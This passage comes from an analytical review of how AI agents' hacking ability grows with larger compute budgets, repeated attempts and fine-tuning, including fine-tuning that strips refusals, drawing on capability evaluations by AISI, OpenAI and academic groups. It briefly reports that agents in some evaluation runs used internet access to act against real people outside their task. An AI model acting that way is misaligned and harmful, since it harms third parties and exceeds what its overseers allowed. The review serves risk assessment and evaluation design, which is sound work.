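The revised workflow did best of these according to the failure counts, solving 22.8 puzzles after two rounds of revision. That is 15% more than the unmodified agent solved in one set of runs and 9% more than it solved in the other. Both gains are well short of the 40% available on targets that the attacker can reset.

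Wei and colleagues conclude that on a small budget the main danger is what an attacker can do during the attack, and that testers should assess resettable and one-shot targets separately. The second conclusion follows easily from the results, but the first depends on how they accounted for preparation. They counted all of it against one set of 36 puzzles, although an attacker could train an agent once and use it against any number of targets. On the other hand, the 7.1 hours cover one successful training run, and they note that attackers would normally have to try several settings before finding one that worked.

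The one-shot test was also more forgiving than a real target that gives an attacker only one chance. It counted the first attempt at a puzzle in a container, where the agent could make mistakes for 20 rounds without locking an account or alerting anybody.

### How far the result carries

Qwen2.5-Coder dates from 2024 and was a modest model even when the study appeared. Fan and colleagues' four models solved between 14.5% and 30.4% of the NYU puzzles in a single attempt, with a simple scaffold and no improvement. Wei and colleagues' agent solved about 3%. The absolute scores are now out of date. They weren't a record at the time either, because Turtayev and colleagues had already reached 95% on InterCode with OpenAI's models and some outside help. A stronger model would start higher on these puzzles and have less room to improve, which is one reason frontier models need separate tests.

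The puzzles are a narrow sample of hacking. They are at high-school level, each has a designed solution, and they have been public for years. Turtayev and colleagues suspected that a model had seen some of them during training when an agent running on GPT-3.5 sometimes produced the flag for a different task. They asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right. Seven of those were probably easy enough to answer at a glance, and the test didn't settle whether the model had seen the other two during training. If Qwen had seen some of the puzzles too, extra attempts would partly have given it more chances to recall the flags.

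Models do seem to score higher on old puzzles than on new ones. *CTFusion* (2026) ran agents in live contests as well as on the NYU collection and found much lower success rates in the live contests. Its three models ranked in the same order on both, so published puzzles may still be good for comparisons. That is mildly reassuring about a relative result such as Wei and colleagues', but their agent probably wouldn't solve 81% of the puzzles in a new competition.

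The test is also small. Wei and colleagues' error bars cover only random variation between runs, on the grounds that every method faced the same 36 puzzles. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but predicting how the agent would do on other puzzles of the same kind also means allowing for the choice of puzzles, which adds a lot of uncertainty. If an agent solves 29 out of 36, the 95% interval for its underlying success rate runs from roughly 65% to 90%. This interval uses Wilson's formula, which is suited to small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

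The direction of the main result still holds, because pass@k can't fall as *k* rises. The size of the result is less certain, and a lead of 0.3 puzzles is too small to show that one method is better than another.

Relative gains can also mislead, because the same improvement is a larger percentage of a lower starting score. In Turtayev and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 puzzles with one attempt and 43 with ten, a gain of 65%. GPT-4 gained 33%, going from 40 to 53, but it solved more puzzles than GPT-4o in both cases. Wei and colleagues' agent started at 58%, so even a perfect score would have been a gain of only 72%.

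The flag checker's accuracy matters too. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied repeated attempts at programming problems, checked by ordinary tests that let some wrong answers through. (Benedikt Stroebl is also joint first author of the hacking study.) A stricter set of tests then showed which passing answers were correct. Weaker models had more wrong answers among their passes. Some could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, whatever the budget, because GPT-4o's first answer was right more often than their passing answers were. When the researchers subtracted points for wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing cost nothing.

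A false pass wastes only a little of an attacker's time if they are rehearsing on a copy of the target, but if they use the faulty exploit on the live target, they may lose their only chance.

Lead author Boyi Wei and colleagues answer most of these doubts by saying that they kept everything simple on purpose and "only scratch the surface" of what an attacker could change. A real attacker could give the agent a web browser, read the failed runs and correct the instructions by hand, use reinforcement learning instead of copying past successes, or spend more than $36. On this view, the 40% is a lower bound. *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes a bubble around each released model that contains everything an attacker could turn it into, and calls this bubble "larger, cheaper, and more dynamic than many expect".

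That is a good answer for this model and puzzles like these, because an attacker with more money and more methods can still use the simple ones and do at least as well. It is a weaker answer for harder targets, because a lower bound measured on easy puzzles doesn't transfer to difficult ones. On the NYU puzzles, the agent had very few successes to select or learn from. When Wei and colleagues extended its attempts from 10 rounds to 30, the average number of puzzles solved rose from 5.1 to 6.8 out of 200.

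## Do stronger models keep gaining from larger budgets, and how should tests allow for it?

Wei and colleagues spent $36 running a modest model on high-school puzzles. AISI has since given stronger models far larger budgets on harder targets. Some of these targets are cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where experts arrange flaws in a chain, so that each break-in makes the next one possible. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network and works towards a final goal.

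### A fixed gain for every doubling

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two of AISI's ranges. One range imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete, and the other imitates an industrial control system and takes seven. Performance rose log-linearly with the number of tokens an agent used, with no plateau. Increasing the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and required no particular skill from the person running the agent.

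"Log-linear" means that multiplying the budget by a given factor always adds the same amount to the score. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on the company network with 10 million tokens. A 59% increase would take it to 15.6, which fits the average of 16 that The Decoder gives for the same model in tests with 100 million. On a straight line between those points, each doubling adds about 1.7 steps:

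| Tokens | Steps completed, on the fitted line |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 9.8 |
| 20 million | 11.5 |
| 40 million | 13.3 |
| 80 million | 15.0 |
| 160 million | 16.8 |

Each doubling in the table adds 1.7 steps, but the first takes 10 million extra tokens and the last takes 80 million. The last row goes beyond what AISI tested. If the trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need about 70 billion tokens to finish all 32 steps, so a larger budget alone would probably not be enough. Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens, which Opus 4.6 would need about 1.3 billion to match.

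The 59% increase is in progress through the network, not in the number of successful attacks. No model in the study completed the attack on the company network. The best run completed 22 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 6 of the estimated 14 hours for the whole attack, so the steps it didn't reach were slower. On the industrial range, even the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

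AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint experiment with Irregular, a firm that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. Each used its own private tasks, with AISI allowing 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowing 1,000 turns. Both let the agent replace older parts of its record with a summary, so that long attempts were less likely to exceed the amount of text the model could take in, a limit that Wei and colleagues had run into. Models from November 2025 benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed, while older models gained less. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI warns that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, but both teams saw the same pattern on their separate tasks.

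*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares AISI's hacking results with tests in other fields. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models' scores were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens. On the company network, which AISI calls The Last Ones, three out of five models' scores were still rising at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it could get no further, and Mythos Preview at a high score.

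Stronger models gain more from a large budget until the test has little left for them to solve. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's main collection every time with only 2.5 million tokens each. More tokens could hardly raise that score, but that is a limit of the collection, and GPT-5.5 might still gain from a larger budget on other tests.

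Newer models may also benefit less from splitting a budget into short attempts. Wei and colleagues got most of their gain by repeating short attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget among ten attempts at command-line tasks from TerminalBench, average success rose from 65.7% to 72.0%. But Opus 4.6 did worse with ten attempts than with one long one, and newer models generally gained less from the split. They didn't test hacking tasks. If the same pattern holds for hacking, targets that allow only one attempt are less protected than the $36 experiment suggested, provided nobody interrupts the attacker.

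### How much of the gain depends on feedback?

AISI's *More compute, more capability* concludes that extra compute helps most where agents can check their own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. Its example of little benefit is HealthBench, a set of medical questions on which every model levelled off within the usual budget. The overall finding is the most direct support so far for Wei and colleagues' view that verifiers make hacking agents unusually easy to improve.

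Medicine and hacking differ in many other ways, so the contrast alone can't show that feedback is the cause. McFadyen and colleagues tested this more directly by varying the feedback within each of five benchmarks, none of them about hacking. In half the runs, the model learned whether each answer was right (or, on HealthBench, received a score). In the other half, it learned only that its answer had been saved. The model could keep submitting answers in all runs. The table shows how many percentage points these further answers added to the success rate.

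| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Models did better with feedback on every benchmark, but the effect on success was statistically significant only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. TerminalBench is probably the benchmark most like hacking, and feedback there mainly reduced the number of answers models needed. They reached 90% of their total gain by the fifth answer with feedback and by the fourteenth without it.

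HealthBench fits AISI's explanation poorly. Even in the runs where the model received a score after every answer, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only about half a point, so a lack of feedback can't be why those runs levelled off.

On the other hand, the comparison understates what a verifier is worth to an attacker. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run without feedback as solved if any of its answers was right, so the graders picked out the correct answer, which an attacker with no verifier couldn't do. The agents in these runs could also still run programs and read the error messages, and lacked only a verdict on their final answer. The experiment tests only whether a right-or-wrong signal helps a model keep searching, which is one part of what a verifier does.

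AISI did not test hacking without a success signal. Its agents always learned whether they had succeeded, though they got no signal of partial progress. The results fit the verifier argument well, but they can't show how much of the gain would disappear without the verifier. To measure that, an experiment could give the same agents the same targets and withhold the success signal in half the runs. AISI lists where extra compute helps, and why, as an open question.

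### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it. The data covered 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. AISI describes the relationship as a power law, in which one quantity grows as a fixed power of the other, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. Its rule of thumb is that a task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions.

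If the exponent describes how tokens grow with human time, those round numbers rise too fast to fit it. Even with an exponent of 1, an hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The numbers fit better if the exponent describes how human time grows with tokens. Either way, the points scatter widely around the trend, so testers can use it to estimate only a rough budget.

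A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI now estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, up from the study's 14, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, no model would have completed it, even those that could finish the attack with a larger budget.

The same problem affects estimates of progress. AISI reports an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long an expert would take, that a model completes 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises the estimate from roughly two hours to 14. In May 2026, the longest task in AISI's collection was 12 hours, so the higher estimate probably involves some extrapolation. The trend over the past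 year is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of it. However, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

### Recent results on the ranges

AISI has had to build harder ranges quickly. The table gives the runs that reached the final goal.

| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
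| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is the hardest range so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in, so the models had to find weaknesses that its designers had missed. A fault in the test equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for the test, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do with these models.

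According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a misconfiguration made the range somewhat easier than AISI intended. The agents started with wider access to internal systems, although they still had no login details. The next version will test outside attackers separately from those who already have a foothold.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed most of them and looked unreliable, although it actually succeeded in every run.

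In the tests on real software and hardware described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges in the top difficulty category. It succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 14%, 15% and 17%. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels seem to be only a rough guide to difficulty.

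### What the tests should change

Wei and colleagues want testers to allow more and longer attempts and to prove that the score has levelled off. They also want them to try versions of the agent that an attacker might plausibly build. This approach, which they call dynamic risk assessment, would replace a single score for the released model with an estimate of how capable an attacker could make it on a given budget.

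Their survey of earlier evaluations shows that practice was far from this in early 2025. InterCode's creators had varied the length of an attempt, but only up to ten rounds. The NYU collection's creators allowed five attempts and Cybench's allowed three. OpenAI allowed 12 for o3 and o4-mini, according to their system card (the report on a model's abilities and risks that a developer publishes with it). Only the American and British government test of o1 varied both attempts and rounds. The creators of EnIGMA, a hacking agent with extra tools, varied neither.

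AISI has since adopted much of the part about budgets. It tests models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports scores against the amount spent. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which more compute no longer lets a model solve new tasks.

In March 2026, AISI found that some organisations reported their limits on tokens, turns and time, but not consistently. *CT0* (2026), an October paper on a security model, criticises some published high scores for omitting the token budget and other details needed to reproduce them. It calls such scores legitimate upper bounds for judging risk, but argues that a Cybench score without a budget "measures the budget as much as the model". Its own comparison used a very small budget, with one attempt of at most five steps per question.

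A small fixed budget is reasonable for comparing models. AISI similarly keeps its 2.5-million-token limit for time horizons because without it the newest models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated. Using such a score to decide whether a model is safe would be a mistake.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card, from 17 November, is probably the most important of late 2026 for hacking. Thesis9 reports that it rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical", the highest risk level in OpenAI's framework. A model can reach that level if, unaided, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target given only a general goal. The definition doesn't specify a budget or number of attempts. AISI's results support the rating.

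A few successes can show that a model is dangerous, even if testers don't know where its performance levels off. But to show that a model is below the threshold, they need evidence that more attempts or tokens wouldn't change the answer. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at the lower level, "High". The model failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Wei and colleagues' demand for proof of saturation is strongest for below-threshold verdicts like this one.

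Refusals can also hide what a model can do. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that refusals could dominate the hacking scores of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable, so a low score partly reflected the safeguards. AISI avoids this by testing with the safeguards off. Testers who want to know how models perform in ordinary use need a separate test with the safeguards on.

Progress on testing modified agents seems slower. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout and call their results a conservative lower bound, much as Wei and colleagues did. This matters because the newer of AISI's two versions of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones twice as often as the older one, although Anthropic had not released a new model in between. Full testing of modified versions would also include fine-tuning a model for hacking before release, to see how dangerous an attacker could make it.

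### What it costs, and when to stop

Computing is fairly cheap for a government institute. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost around $3,500 per model. Irregular's longest challenges cost nearly $100 a run. Twelve runs of the Zero Energy range at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000. But AISI spent five months designing, building and securing that range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

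Long tests with realistic tools also carry risks. AISI had given agents internet access because real attackers have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, agents used this access to act against real people outside their task. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Internet access was off for Zero Energy.

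Deciding when to stop is harder, because a log-linear curve never levels off by itself. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the score is still rising at the budget limit as

(score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2),

which gives percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They count a curve as nearly level if the result is below 1. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, the last doubling must add less than 0.3 points. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five runs each, a model has 355 runs. One late success adds 0.28 points, and two add 0.56. So two lucky runs are enough to make a curve count as still rising, and a tester with an ordinary number of runs can't show saturation with much confidence.

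Irregular suggests using cost per success as a guide, meaning the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. Suppose every attempt spends its full budget. If 2% of attempts succeed with a $2 budget, each success costs $100. If 25% succeed with $10, each success costs $40, and if 40% succeed with $50, each costs $125. The $10 budget is the cheapest per success. In longer runs, the extra money mostly goes to attempts that have already gone wrong.

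That is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but it doesn't measure the limit of the model's ability. In the example, the largest budget gives the best chance on any single attempt, and an attacker who wants one particular target may be willing to pay for it. A tester could reasonably report both numbers.

### Networks with active defenders

The more serious objection is that the simulated networks lack a security team. AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automated security controls, but nobody watches the agent or responds to it. The results therefore can't show whether these models could stay hidden or keep their access on a live network. AISI's curves also can't show whether a larger budget would help as much there, since each extra action gives someone another chance to notice the agent.

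RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to such tests, and AISI said in May that it was working on this. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran attacking agents on several ranges, first alone and then against AI agents that secured the machines and responded to intrusions. With the best defensive set-up, the share of flags the attacker captured fell from 100% to zero on a network of six machines and on one of 30. On a military-style range, the attacker took all 16 machines when they were undefended and none against the defender.

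Those are large effects, but the conditions helped the defenders. In one set-up, a single defending agent fully controlled every machine. The attacks on the six- and 30-machine networks lasted only an hour, so we can learn little from them about an attacker who has days. Several of the researchers also work for companies that sell security AI or cyber ranges.

The defenders' success also varied. On a simulated business network, a defending agent running on Opus 4.6 slowed the attack to a third of its speed and cut the number of captured machines by 45%. A smaller model noticed the attacker ten times faster on the same network, but it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

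## Does further training make a model better at hacking?

A larger budget doesn't change the model, but an attacker can also retrain it. Early evidence suggested that retraining achieves little. Wei and colleagues trained their agent on 33 of its own successes, and it then solved about as many puzzles in a single attempt as before. OpenAI later tried much more serious training on a better model and also saw hardly any gain. Results from 2026 show much larger gains, though the biggest are on tasks close to those the models trained on.

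### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers retrained the larger of the model's two versions as an attacker might and measured how dangerous it became. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning.

The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect suitable training tasks, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could do a lot of extra training but not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers also used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, which few real attackers would have.

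One aim was to stop the model refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0% with little loss of ability, but this made no difference to the hacking scores because the original model had never refused the hacking tests.

The other aim was to make the model better at hacking. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, including high-school and university ones, and kept a set of professional challenges for the final test. They also tested it on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

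On the professional challenges, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. On the simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. OpenAI's o3, a hosted model released a few months earlier, matched or beat every version of gpt-oss on every hacking test.

The researchers also tried having gpt-oss imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, and having it choose between several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

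Wallace and colleagues also extended a fitted curve to estimate that, through repetition alone, the model would need 367 attempts per task to reach 75% on the professional challenges. They note that a well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts when searching open-source code on their own machines, but that the number would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

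OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the retrained model had not reached the "High" level for hacking. That finding contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

### Why the training achieved so little

Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw had little to do with security. The model misjudged time limits, waited on slow commands, garbled its tool calls, used hints poorly, and gave up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so the researchers were not surprised that training on a few hundred hacking challenges didn't fix these problems. Web access didn't help much either. The model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing produced something useful only 4% of the time.

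This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. Testing it would have required giving the same security training to models with different levels of general skill. Based on the study's list of limitations, the training set may instead have been too small and too narrow. It covered cryptography puzzles well but contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffold was also basic, and the margins of error on the hacking tests were wide.

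Wallace and colleagues scored the model by pass@12, which may also have hidden some improvement. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a pass@12 of 93%. If training doubled its success rate to 40%, the change would matter a great deal to an attacker with one chance, but pass@12 would rise only to 99.8%. The problem is smaller for tasks that the agent almost never solves, where going from a 1% to a 2% success rate raises pass@12 from 11% to 22%.

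OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring answer, but it asked outsiders to check the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the urgent ones. The review was narrow because OpenAI ruled out anything that would take more than 14 business days and did not ask METR to consider an attacker with more resources than the one in the study. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's account before publication. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for what counts as High, so an outsider cannot tell how far below the High threshold gpt-oss was.

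The negative result is good evidence about gpt-oss, a model from 2025, but weak evidence about what the same training would do to a current model. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at the same pace. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking became OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High hacking ability, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

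### Specialised versions of the same model

OpenAI has since trained models specifically for security work and offers them to approved defenders. Each has a general-purpose counterpart, so comparing the two helps show the effect of the training.

The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber came out in June 2026. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) gives its scores next to those of GPT-5.5:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
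|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro (finding flaws in complex software and demonstrating them) | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ExploitGym (turning known flaws into working exploits) | 25.95% | 39.5% |

The gain on ExploitGym is large, at about 50% over GPT-5.5's score. The gain on CyberGym is small enough that errors in that benchmark's crash check could matter.

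Some of the improvement may reflect willingness rather than skill, because OpenAI also trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests. The same may be true of its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of a set of sensitive security requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% even with the outer safeguards removed.

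Despite that advantage, GPT-5.6-Cyber did not beat Sol on every test. It did better on ExploitGym and on a test of finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on another test of finding flaws, which also graded the written report, and OpenAI thinks its reports were sometimes too short. It also did worse on ExploitBench, which requires turning a flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a full exploit. Sol did best there within the usual limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed when both models had 600.

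Refusals can't explain GPT-5.6-Cyber's losses, because it refused less often than the other model. Its lower refusal rate might explain part of its wins, and so might its tendency to use more tokens. OpenAI says the model improved on some specialised tasks "that we directly trained for", but not by enough to reach the Critical level.

OpenAI's next general model, Astra, reached the level that specialised training of the old one had not. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra only days earlier, after it showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests. This doesn't prove that general skill was the cause, because Astra's training may have included security tasks.

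### Security tasks in ordinary training

At least one developer now openly includes security tasks in training. Xiaomi trained *MiMo-V2.6* on reinforcement-learning tasks, of which 68% were programming and 4% were security (reproducing known flaws). The model's score on Xiaomi's own security benchmark rose during this training.

The finished models scored far higher than their predecessor on public security benchmarks too. Pro is the larger of the two new models and Flash is less than a third of its size. Xiaomi gave the following scores, in per cent:

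| Benchmark | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | – |
| SEC-bench Pro | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 | 79.1 |
| ExploitBench | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 78.5 |
| ExploitGym | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 30.3 |

Both new models did best on CyberGym, which tests almost exactly what they had practised. Xiaomi corrected that benchmark's check before using it, so Xiaomi's scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's. On the two benchmarks that require exploits, the new models improved but still scored well below GPT-5.6 Sol.

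Flash did as well as Pro on CyberGym, but scored only about a third as high on ExploitGym and about half as high on ExploitBench. Practice seems able to help a smaller model catch up with a larger one on the practised task, while the larger model keeps its advantage on harder work that builds on that task. However, both models scored so close to 100% on CyberGym that the test could have missed a real difference between them.

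The improvement can't all be credited to the security tasks, because the new models also went through other stages of training, including a final one after the reinforcement learning. Their general skills improved just as much. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, Pro scored 71.9%, up from 19.0% for its predecessor. To find out how much the security tasks contributed, Xiaomi would have to train a second copy of the model without them.

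### A small model with a narrow skill

The largest effect relative to cost comes from a university study, *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model with four billion parameters, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Its task was privilege escalation on Linux, which means using an ordinary user account to gain full control of a machine. A program can check whether the attempt succeeded.

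Further training raised a small model's success rate from 40.8% to 93.3% on 12 hacking scenarios, each run ten times with at most 20 rounds per run. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every run. With only five rounds, the trained small model succeeded in 78.3% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 66.7%.

These percentages are for single attempts, so repeated tries did not inflate them. But the training used help from a stronger model, which breaks Wei and colleagues' rule against outside assistance. Some of the gain may also have come from learning to use the tools properly and needing less guidance. When the researchers shortened the instructions, the untrained model's success rate fell from 42.1% to 21.7%, while the trained model's rate never dropped below 88.3%.

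The improvement was mostly limited to the types of flaw the model had practised on. Ten of the 12 test scenarios involved types that had appeared in training, though with new details, and the trained model solved those every time. Normann and colleagues had deliberately left one type out of training. On the scenario that tested it, the model succeeded in 2 runs out of 10, and the other 8 were its only failures. In most of these, it recognised the weakness but could not complete the attack.

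With one withheld scenario and ten runs, the true success rate could be from about 6% to 51%, but the difference from the other scenarios is far too large to be luck. Gemma 4 31B, a larger open-weight model from Google, solved the withheld scenario every time without special training, so its success probably came from general knowledge.

With longer training, every version the researchers trained eventually got worse on unfamiliar practice machines, though it still did well on the ones it had trained on. They had to use a copy saved early in training. Wei and colleagues similarly found that doubling the training did more harm than good.

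### Which explanation fits?

The later results look much better than OpenAI's. Better training methods could explain the difference, but so could stronger starting models, more numerous and varied tasks, better checks, or benchmarks closer to the training tasks.

The best-supported explanation is that further training helps most on tasks similar to the training tasks. Normann and colleagues tested this by withholding one type of flaw from training, and the success rate on it collapsed. GPT-5.6-Cyber and the MiMo models show a similar but less clear pattern. Task similarity can also explain part of OpenAI's disappointing result. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on easier challenges and tested it on professional ones, which is a harder test of transfer than new examples of familiar flaws. But all of them were capture-the-flag challenges, so sharing a general format was evidently not enough.

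A better check doesn't explain the gap between OpenAI's study and the university one well, because both used targets where a program can confirm success with very little doubt, and only one reported a large gain. Xiaomi's check may well have helped its models, but showing this would require comparing them with models given the same training under the old check.

A model with four billion parameters made a large gain on a narrow skill, so that kind of gain doesn't require a stronger starting model. The starting model's strength seems to matter much more for harder work. gpt-oss scored 0% on the simulated networks, so it had no successes there to learn from. The stronger general models also kept their lead on exploit development, and Gemma succeeded on the withheld scenario without further training.

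The number and variety of tasks remain the hardest factor to judge. None of these comparisons changes the amount of security training while keeping the model, the check and the test the same. Wallace and colleagues were probably right to suspect that their small training set limited their results, but the evidence can't show how much a larger one would have helped.

The argument over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell what kind of training makes a model better at hacking. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. A commentator argued in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) that explicit reinforcement learning on hacking was the more likely cause. Neither account is based on a comparison of two versions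 of the model. The distinction between training on coding and training on hacking may also be partly artificial, because finding a subtle bug and testing whether it matters is both ordinary programming work and the start of an attack.

### Who can afford it

Training costs vary with the aim. Normann and colleagues estimate that training their small model cost $121, about three times Wei and colleagues' budget. That estimate leaves out the versions they trained but didn't keep, and the time of several researchers. Even so, a competent small group could afford the work.

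Such a group would get a private agent that is cheap to run and reliable at a few familiar tasks, but it would not get new abilities. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model that needs about 20 times as much memory as the small model, succeeded in 99.2% of runs on the same test without extra training. The small model's cost per success was less than half of DeepSeek's and about 1/83 of Opus 4.7's.

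Broad improvement costs far more. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash, on top of the earlier and much larger job of building the models. If the security tasks cost the same per task as everything else, their 4% share of Pro's training comes to about $100,000. But an attacker couldn't get the same result by paying for that portion alone, because it relied on general skills that the rest of the training built. AI companies and governments can train on this scale, and perhaps a few of the richest criminal groups could too, if they can also hire people who know how to do it.

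For most attackers, waiting for a better general model is cheaper than further training. In one of OpenAI's flaw-finding tests, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model less than two months old at the time.

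## Does hacking pay enough to fund the improvement?

Wei and colleagues' second premise is that successful hacking pays. An attacker whose agent earns more than it costs can keep improving it. The improvements described so far range in cost from $36 for computing and $121 for training a small model to the $2.6 million Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning.

The amount of money stolen could also serve as a score, because it shows whether an attack worked and how well. A ransom can pay for a great deal of computing, but it can be a poor score because it may arrive weeks after the break-in and its size depends on how much the victim can pay. Finding the flag in a practice puzzle gives an agent instant feedback but no money.

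A smart contract is a program that holds the money itself, so a successful attack takes it directly, with no employee to approve the transfer. The money taken is both the payment and the score. On a copy of the blockchain, an agent can get the same score without stealing anything.

### Thefts on a copied blockchain

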